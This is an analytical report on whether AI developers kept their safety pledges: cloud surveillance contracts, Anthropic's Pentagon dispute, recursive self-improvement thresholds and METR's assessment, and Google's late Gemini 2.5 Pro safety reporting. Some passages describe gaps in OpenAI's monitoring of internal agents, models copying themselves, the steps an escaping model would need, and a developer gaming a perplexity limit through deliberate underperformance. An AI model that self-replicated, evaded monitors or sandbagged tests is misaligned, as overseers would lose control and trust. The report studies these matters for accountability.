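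On 6 August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Its sources said the recordings came from broad or mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, Microsoft's president told employees that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's report (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services.

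The reviewers did this without opening any of the ministry's files, because Microsoft's privacy commitments to customers ruled that out. They used Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages, to check parts of the story. The evidence included information on the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The Guardian's sources could describe what was in the files, and Smith acknowledged that they had information Microsoft could not access.

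Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that the ministry had a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. Microsoft has since begun to change how it reviews national security contracts before signing them, and has opened a new channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. The general manager of Microsoft Israel will leave after the investigation, according to Arab News' *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over spy probe* (2026).

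Microsoft used outside lawyers, but it was still judging a dispute in which it had an interest. The summary doesn't specify which parts of The Guardian's report the evidence supported, and neither the summary nor Smith states outright that the ministry broke the terms. They also don't address whether Microsoft broke its own promise. Smith wrote that Microsoft does "not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians". If The Guardian was right, Microsoft had been providing such technology, perhaps without its leaders knowing.

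Google could presumably have investigated in the same way in 2024, since it had the CloudEx account's records and could have closed the account. But no one had publicly made an accusation about the account, and by the time the former employee complained, Google had removed the pledge.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms for the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) prohibited two uses of Claude: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive described fully autonomous weapons as those that choose and attack targets automatically, with humans "out of the loop entirely". This definition is much more specific than Google's "directly facilitate injury", and narrower. Amodei listed operational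 planning among Claude's existing military uses and called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy. The department could therefore use Claude to help plan a lethal strike without violating either limit, as long as people chose the target.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026, and Amodei refused on 26 February. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

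The government argued that the armed forces can't let a supplier restrict lawful operations. In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Officials also doubted that they could rely on Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length, describes a memorandum by an under secretary about an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. The under secretary wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and has also said that its two exceptions are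 about broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate Pentagon designation under a 2018 procurement law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The judges held, two to one, that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Henderson dissented because she did not think the law was meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions on use. Anthropic's request for the full court to rehear the case was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels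 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

The two cases were about the government's reaction to Anthropic's terms, not about whether the department had violated them, which Anthropic would have had trouble finding out. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the limits as purely contractual, because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and can't directly see how the department uses Claude. The government's version of Claude records risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic can't access the scores. Microsoft, by comparison, could consult its own records and switch services off.

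Anthropic's own conduct was much easier to judge. Hegseth demanded that it remove two identifiable restrictions by a certain date, and Amodei publicly refused. But the wording gave Anthropic no power over its customer. The department could respond by ending the relationship and barring the company from other defence work.

### A contract can be as weak as a principle

In 2026, after dropping its pledge, Google agreed to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". According to Nolan, the agreement says the technology "is not intended" and "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's terms prohibited much the same uses, but experts say Google's wording imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

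Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had tried to prevent the deal, wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and must modify its safety filters at the government's request. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group on AI law, also read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use. So if a safety filter stopped Gemini from recognising soldiers in drone footage, and the Pentagon asked Google to change the filter, Google might breach its contract by refusing.

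## Has the principle on recursive self-improvement been broken?

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving AI systems, so that each generation speeds up the making of the next. Asilomar principle 22 calls for strict measures on systems designed to do this. In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress through AI, so the situation the principle's drafters worried about has plausibly begun. But it is hard to show that anyone has broken the principle, because it doesn't specify who must take the measures or the minimum they must meet. Anthropic's threshold is far more specific, but most of the evidence for judging whether it has been met is confidential.

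### The wording of principle 22

The Future of Life Institute's principle applies to AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that "could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity". Whether it covers today's leading models depends on how one reads these phrases.

"Designed to" most naturally refers to what the developer intended, since the drafters could have written "capable of". On that reading, a general-purpose model that turns out to be good at AI research isn't covered, however much it speeds up its developer's work. That gap is odd, because an accidental acceleration could be at least as dangerous as a planned one. But intention is becoming easier to show. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. OpenAI has openly set a goal of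 building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The prefix "self" is also ambiguous. The clause covers a good deal of what AI developers do if "self" means a developer's line of models, but hardly any of it if "self" means a particular model, since a Claude model that helps build the next one doesn't change its own weights. The word "recursively" favours the broader reading because it suggests a process that repeats over generations.

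"Could lead to" is easy to satisfy, because a critic needs to show only that rapid growth is possible. But "rapidly" has no specified rate, and AI models were improving quickly long before they could help with research.

The principle requires "strict safety and control measures". A developer that let a model redesign its successors with no safeguards at all would clearly violate this. If the developer had some safeguards, it and its critics could disagree about whether they were strict.

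The most useful evidence on this point concerns OpenAI, whose monitors didn't run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, later reported vulnerabilities in how OpenAI had monitored its internal agents up to 21 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this. Given gaps like these, a critic could reasonably deny that the measures were strict. The critic would still have to show that the agents were of the kind the principle covers, and the agents in the Hugging Face case were taking cybersecurity tests.

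### AI that writes most of a developer's code

By August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

The clause doesn't cover this if Claude is a tool that people use to carry out their own research plans. Programmers have long used software to write better software, and people don't call a compiler (a program that turns code into instructions for a machine) recursively self-improving. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

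Each model writes some of the code that produces the next, which is better at writing code. This falls under principle 22 if recursive self-improvement can involve people. The text doesn't require the process to run without them. The drafters used the word "autonomous" in principles 8, 10 and 18, so its absence here is some evidence that they didn't intend such a requirement.

The second reading is somewhat better on everything except "designed to". But the share of code is weak evidence of rapid improvement on either reading. Kwa (2026) points out that eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He still estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his METR colleagues dispute the note's conclusions.

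### Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds

Safety frameworks replace "rapidly increasing quality" with thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has two ways to meet the one for AI research. Under the first, Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", which has occurred if:

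- Anthropic has come to "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities
- it is plausible that the automation of research or engineering is a substantial cause, such that continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power for training triples in a baseline year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the "effective scaleup" is 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, it would be 9 × 9 = 81. Progress has to be compared with both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models.

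This is much more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, if training compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year to reach 81. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress must be three times as fast as before. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, and only labour speeds up, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. She takes that speed-up to be between two and three, which requires four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so her rough guess is that labour would currently have to increase tenfold. Anthropic could therefore have made its researchers several times as productive and still be below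 its threshold.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model is "High" if its impact, compared with 2024, is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". It is "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it sustains for several months a pace at which a generational improvement takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. At that pace, an improvement like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, which the company gives as an example, would take about four weeks. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI measured self-improvement with tests of coding and research, including problems that had each delayed one of its major projects by at least a day.

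A sustained doubling of progress through AI would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold one. It would probably still put a model above OpenAI's High level, because that level's one assistant per researcher is much less than the tenfold increase in labour that Cotra infers.

The consequences differ too. At its Critical threshold, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic lists measures it will take but doesn't promise to pause. The measures include ambitious security projects and an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for problems.

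Alongside these plans, Anthropic recommends what the whole industry should do at the same threshold. For example, it says a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the most access couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. This is a decent definition of the "strict" measures in principle 22, and a critic could hold developers to it. Anthropic would respond that it explicitly declined to commit to these recommendations on its own, because if a cautious developer paused alone, the least careful ones might set the pace.

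### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence on whether Anthropic reached its threshold. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

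Several other figures for the speed-up at Anthropic are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | Code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 | Kwa |
| About 12 times | Staff's informal reports of their own speed-up from internal models | Cotra |
| 1.9 times | Growth since October 2025 in Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Bot Mutiny |
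| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same growth under other choices of analysis | Bot Mutiny |
| 1.4 times | The estimate when METR includes models from all developers | Bot Mutiny |

Only the last three concern the rate of progress in capabilities, as the threshold does. They are compatible with a doubling but don't establish one. METR suggests that the drop to 1.4 may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The index is also becoming less informative as models approach full marks on its tests.

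An outsider with access only to released models would have seen less. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with one jump followed by progress at the old pace, but that Anthropic's internal models rule this out.

The cause is harder to establish than the rate. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. But it thinks other factors influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics by April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new technique like this can speed up progress even if people do all the research.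 Anthropic's second condition allows for this uncertainty because it requires only that a large role for automation be "plausible".

#### What METR could see and publish

Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers changed during 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the company's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the internal report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

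On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said that METR would publish its results. The team's six members received company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). But METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models for its November assessment, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

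For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether its findings depended on it, and could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help its competitors move faster.

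The reason for the redactions is respectable, since publishing the methods behind a doubling of progress could help competitors double theirs, which would defeat the purpose of a safety assessment. But the public has to take METR's word for much of the argument. METR acknowledges that this requires more trust than is ideal, and that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. It received no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

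Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. A similar breakdown of OpenAI's compute would help to settle the dispute over its 20% pledge.

### "Observe or expect"

Anthropic and METR disagreed about the threshold before Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

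"Not yet by a factor of 2" therefore fairly summarized Anthropic's central estimate but conveyed its uncertainty poorly. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording relied heavily on a difference that nobody could detect.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR had also agreed with the conclusion of the previous risk report, from February, but faulted the argument. In its review of that report, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no", and it recommended evidence that would give earlier warning.

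In early November, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and the next day Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the project, argued that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus again to say that it had. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

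The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

The words "or expect" made the determination possible, and they are a sensible addition. Without them, a company would meet the threshold only by observing a doubling, after the acceleration had begun and when there might be little time left to prepare. But the policy doesn't specify how far ahead the expectation may reach. A company that expects progress to double five years from now has arguably met the threshold already, and on that reading Anthropic may have met it well before November. Expectations are also the hardest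 part for outsiders to check, because METR lists forecasts and details of bottlenecks among the things it saw but couldn't describe.

Meeting the threshold brings Anthropic's planned measures into force but is not itself a breach. To show a breach, a critic would now have to show that one of those measures is missing. Some are easy to check, such as publishing risk reports that at least one disinterested outside expert has reviewed, but only people inside the company can see whether it monitors everything.

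### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind had reached a different conclusion about its own work a few weeks earlier. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

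If this is right, AI can write most of a company's code without making its models improve faster, and Google would not have met Anthropic's threshold in October, at least on observed progress.

But on 29 November The News International published *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements could be true. AI may have become more useful since October, or it may have kept progress on trend as further gains got harder. Most likely, the two statements were based on different tests. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI helping to build its successors, which can happen at any speed, while the October report was about whether progress had accelerated.

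The interview is the more damaging of the two for principle 22, because a senior figure at a leading developer used the principle's own term to describe his company's work. He could hardly object if critics asked which strict measures apply. His best reply would be that the October figures show a steady rate of improvement, and the clause covers only self-improvement that could lead to rapid gains. That reply is weak, because a steady rate so far doesn't rule out a rapid one.

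### Did AI models cross a "red line" by copying themselves?

Principle 22 also covers self-replication. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could often create a separate, working copy of themselves without human help.

The term "red line" was already in use. At a meeting in Beijing earlier that year, a group of Chinese and Western scientists had declared that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The Fudan researchers approved the copying by asking for it, but didn't assist. Read literally, the declaration requires copying to be impossible without both, so the models crossed the line. They didn't cross it if the declaration was meant only to rule out unauthorised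 copying.

Critics object that the result shows much less than the title suggests. The models copied themselves because people told them to, so the result shows that they could do it, not that they were inclined to. Anyone can download these models and copy them, whereas a model escaping from a developer would have to obtain guarded weights, find and pay for computers, and avoid being shut down. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for these separate steps. The institute found that the best models at the time could manage many of the steps but struggled with others, and judged that they posed no credible threat of replicating on their own. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the objection applies to the claim made in 2024 and gives no assurance about models in 2026.

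The finding still matters despite these objections. A model that can't copy itself even when asked certainly can't do so in secret, but the researchers gave some reason to think that some models can now copy themselves when asked, so inability may no longer rule out secret copying.

It is hard to call the experiment a breach of principle 22, though. Neither Meta nor Alibaba designed its model to replicate itself. The researchers arguably designed their setup for that, but one copy in a controlled test isn't a rapid increase in quantity. The Beijing declaration is easier to violate because it covers what a system can do, so a successful demonstration is enough.

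### Would one number settle it?

Under the capability limits that Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November, developers would show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of steps. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity as the yardstick, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

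A limit on perplexity would leave much less room for argument than "rapidly" or "dramatic acceleration". Once developers had agreed on the test text and how to divide it into words or parts of words, anyone who ran the test on the same model would get the same result. METR's estimates for Anthropic, by contrast, ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, which can make it a much better programmer or researcher without making it better at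 predicting text.

The objection about gaming is the easiest to meet. A developer could train its model to do unusually badly on the test text, but an independent body could make this harder by keeping the text secret and running the test itself. Secrecy would not help with the other two objections. A developer could stay just inside the limit while making its models far better at AI research, so recursive self-improvement could go ahead without anyone breaking the rule.

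Setting the limits by comparing models to people is also difficult. In 2022 Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than humans did. Because AI passed human ability on this measure years ago, the limits would have to be set at chosen levels above it, with little to indicate which level is dangerous.

Even a well-chosen numerical limit would only determine when a model's developer had to show that its safeguards were adequate. Somebody would still have to decide whether they were.

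## Did Google break its transparency promises with Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. It published a short card 22 days later, and its results on dangerous capabilities 12 days after that. This delay probably broke the promise on public reporting that Google made to the White House in 2023. But that promise has no deadline, so Google can argue that reporting late still kept it. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers instead accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments of 2024, which was a reasonable but weaker case.

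### From the release to the open letter

In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) called the model Google's most intelligent and "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks". People could use it that day through Google AI Studio, a website for developers, or with a Gemini Advanced subscription. Within days Google also opened it to the hundreds of millions of people who use Gemini for free. The announcement didn't contain the word "safety", as Transformer pointed out that week.

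According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), a spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said the model card was missing because the release was "experimental". By TIME's summary of her account, Google releases experimental versions in a limited way to collect feedback, and publishes a card when it launches the production version.

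| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Released the model without a card |
| 3 April | 9 | Called the release "experimental" |
| 16 April | 22 | Published a short card without results on dangerous capabilities |
| 28 April | 34 | Expanded the card to 17 pages and added those results |
| Late June | About 90 | Published a technical report on the whole 2.5 family |
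| 29 August | 157 | Told TIME who some of the outside testers were |

The lawmakers made their accusation in PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), published on 29 August. PauseAI campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI, and the signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" and asked it to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and say who tests each model and when.

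Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those from Seoul. In April it had called any suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) and TIME both date the Seoul summit to February 2024, but it took place that May. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May.

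### The 2023 promise to report on each release

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies "commit to publish reports" on significant new "public releases". Each report "should include":

- the safety evaluations conducted, including on dangerous capabilities where it is responsible to disclose them
- limitations that affect where people should use the model
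- a discussion of effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias
- the results of adversarial testing

To be in scope, a model must be "overall more powerful" than the industry frontier. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably was, whether the frontier is that of July 2023 or of the release day. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) compares it with rivals on ten tests. On single-attempt scores, Google's model came first on seven and trailed on two coding tests and one test of factual knowledge. A model can be more powerful "overall" without winning every test. In the replies that Fortune and TIME quoted, Google didn't claim that the model was out of scope.

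OpenAI did make that argument about another model in the same month. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's own reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. That is a good argument if the frontier moves with each release, but if the frontier is that of July 2023, OpenAI should have published a report. Whether OpenAI broke its commitment with GPT-4.1 therefore depends on how the ambiguous scope is read, but the ambiguity hardly affects Google's case.

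### Is an experimental release a release?

Doshi's explanation would be reasonable for a trial with a few thousand invited testers. Developers learn from such trials and might run fewer if they had to write a full report before any outsider could try a model. But Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to everyone, saying it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". Kavukcuoglu's announcement also called the experimental version "our first 2.5 release", which makes it hard to deny that this was a "public release" in the sense of the 2023 commitment. The Seoul commitments use "deploying" instead, and the lawmakers argued that a model anyone on the internet can use has been "deployed in every meaningful sense".

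Google's own documents also undermine the distinction. The card of 16 April was for a model called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", which sounds like a later stage than "Experimental", but its benchmark scores came from the experimental version of 25 March. In a footnote to the updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* of 9 May 2025, Google said that the model it had been calling "Preview" was now called "Experimental (03-25)". So the April card described the model the public had already been using for three weeks, and Google had not needed to wait for a more finished model before publishing a card.

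### Can a late report keep a promise that has no deadline?

Google published the report it promised, and its best defence is that the 2023 commitment set no deadline for publication.

Taken literally, though, this would allow a developer to publish its report after withdrawing the model, when it would be of little use. The rest of the document suggests that the companies meant to publish sooner. In the same commitment, they acknowledge that users should understand the known limitations of the systems "they use or interact with", which is difficult if the report comes weeks after people start using them. The introduction goes further, describing a duty to ensure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and explains that this means testing them and "making the results of those assessments public". The introduction is good evidence of what the numbered commitments mean, although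 it isn't one of them.

A fair reading would still allow some delay, such as a few days to finish a document. A delay of 22 days is harder to excuse. Google said it had already tested the model, so it should mainly have had to write up the results. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, suspected that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model". He also considered a more innocent explanation, that Google had a new policy of withholding results until all its users had access.

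Google's cards don't show which explanation is right. The April version states that evaluations took place "prior to release" and lists tests under Google's safety framework among them. The corresponding sentence in the May version omits that phrase. Google may have removed it because the updated card covered two versions of the model. Neither card gives the dates of the tests for dangerous capabilities.

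The May card gives one reason Google may have felt able to release the model early. Tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had made Google confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any of the company's critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Google sets its alert thresholds well below those levels so that it doesn't have to repeat every test on every model.

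Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks, but not a critical level. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its safeguards. The 2023 commitment was meant to make this kind of finding public, yet people had been using the model for about a month before Google published its results on hacking. The finding doesn't show that the release was dangerous.

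### How much detail is enough?

Bankston called the April card "meager". The card's table of safety results listed how five automated scores had changed since an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, violations of Google's safety policies in text conversations had fallen by 3.6%. Google did not say how often either model violated the policies, and it named its dangerous-capability tests without giving results.

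Whether that was enough depends on which promise is being judged. In Seoul, the companies promised to "publicly report" capabilities, limitations and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The April card covered most of this, with benchmark scores, known weaknesses and suitable uses, but it fell well short of the longer list in the 2023 commitment. Google published the dangerous-capability results 12 days after the card, so it can't plausibly say it left them out because publishing them would have been irresponsible.

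Even the May model card didn't discuss fairness or bias. Google covered both in its June technical report, also titled *Gemini 2.5*, where it wrote that its models were more likely to make unfounded inferences about people in images when those people had lighter skin. In the report's automated attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the policy on dangerous content 24.3% of the time, compared with 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

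There are therefore three possible dates on which Google belatedly met its promise. It had published a report by 16 April, and one with results on dangerous capabilities by 28 April, but it did not cover every subject on the 2023 list until June. Missing subjects are less serious than a missing report, because the companies "commit" to publishing a report but say only that it "should" include the listed subjects. The fairest date seems to be 28 April, when Google first published the results that critics had mainly been asking for.

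Google's policy for later models could cause the same problem. The company said it would publish its detailed technical report once per model family, but the 2023 commitment requires a report on every significant release. The policy meets that commitment only if the shorter cards contain everything on the list. Bankston also worried about versions fine-tuned for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the model they are based on.

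### The Seoul promises on transparency and outside testers

The Seoul text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has two clauses on what companies must tell the public, and one supports a stronger accusation than the other.

In clause VII, companies promise to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their commitments on assessing and managing risk, though they may withhold details that are too risky or commercially sensitive to publish. Google had published a safety framework, and in late April it published the results of testing Gemini 2.5 Pro under that framework. The clause sets no deadline and doesn't list what companies must publish, so it is hard to show that Google disclosed too little.

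Clause VIII is more specific. Companies promise to "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" are involved in assessing the risks of their models. The words "if at all" allow a company to involve no outsiders, but the company still has to say so.

Google's April model card didn't mention outside testers. Google mentioned "third party external testers" in the expanded version but didn't name them or publish their findings. In April, it also didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model. Five months after the release, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

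PauseAI's background document *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* calls this an explicit violation of clause VIII. The argument is good, because Google knew whether governments had tested its model and could have disclosed this in one sentence.

Google's best reply would be that the clause is about how it assesses its models in general, so it could publish one description of how it works with outsiders without naming each model's testers. The wording, "the process of assessing the risks of their AI models and systems", allows this reading. But a general description would still have to cover governments, and the May card didn't mention any government's role. Google therefore probably fell short of clause VIII until August, and its reply to TIME may not have been complete. The testers TIME lists don't include an American agency, although the United States is Google's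 home government under the Seoul text.

The strongest accusation is still that Google broke its 2023 commitment, which clearly requires a report for each release and contains good evidence that the report should come promptly. The lawmakers didn't use that commitment in their letter, perhaps because Google had made it to another country's government. They were also slightly unfair to Google when they wrote that "only a minimal 'model card'" had appeared a month after the release, without mentioning the 17-page version or the June report. But they were right that Google had published hardly any detail about outside testing.

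### Testing by the UK institute after the release

Google told TIME that it gave the model to the AI Security Institute only after 25 March. The institute's findings therefore couldn't have influenced the decision to release the model, though they could have influenced later versions.

This alone doesn't show that Google broke its promises. In clause I of the Seoul text, companies promise to assess risks "before deploying" a model, and Google says it ran its own tests before the release. Under the clause, companies "should" also consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", but no particular institute is entitled to early access. In its document, PauseAI accordingly claims only that Google violated the spirit of this clause. Other outsiders may also have tested the model before the release, as TIME doesn't report when they received it.

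The timing makes Google's public defence look misleading. Its spokesperson said that models undergo checks "as part of our development process", including by the UK institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Most readers would assume that the institute checked the model before its public release. The statement is accurate only if development continued after the release, which Google can claim because it had called the release experimental.

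### The UK government's answers

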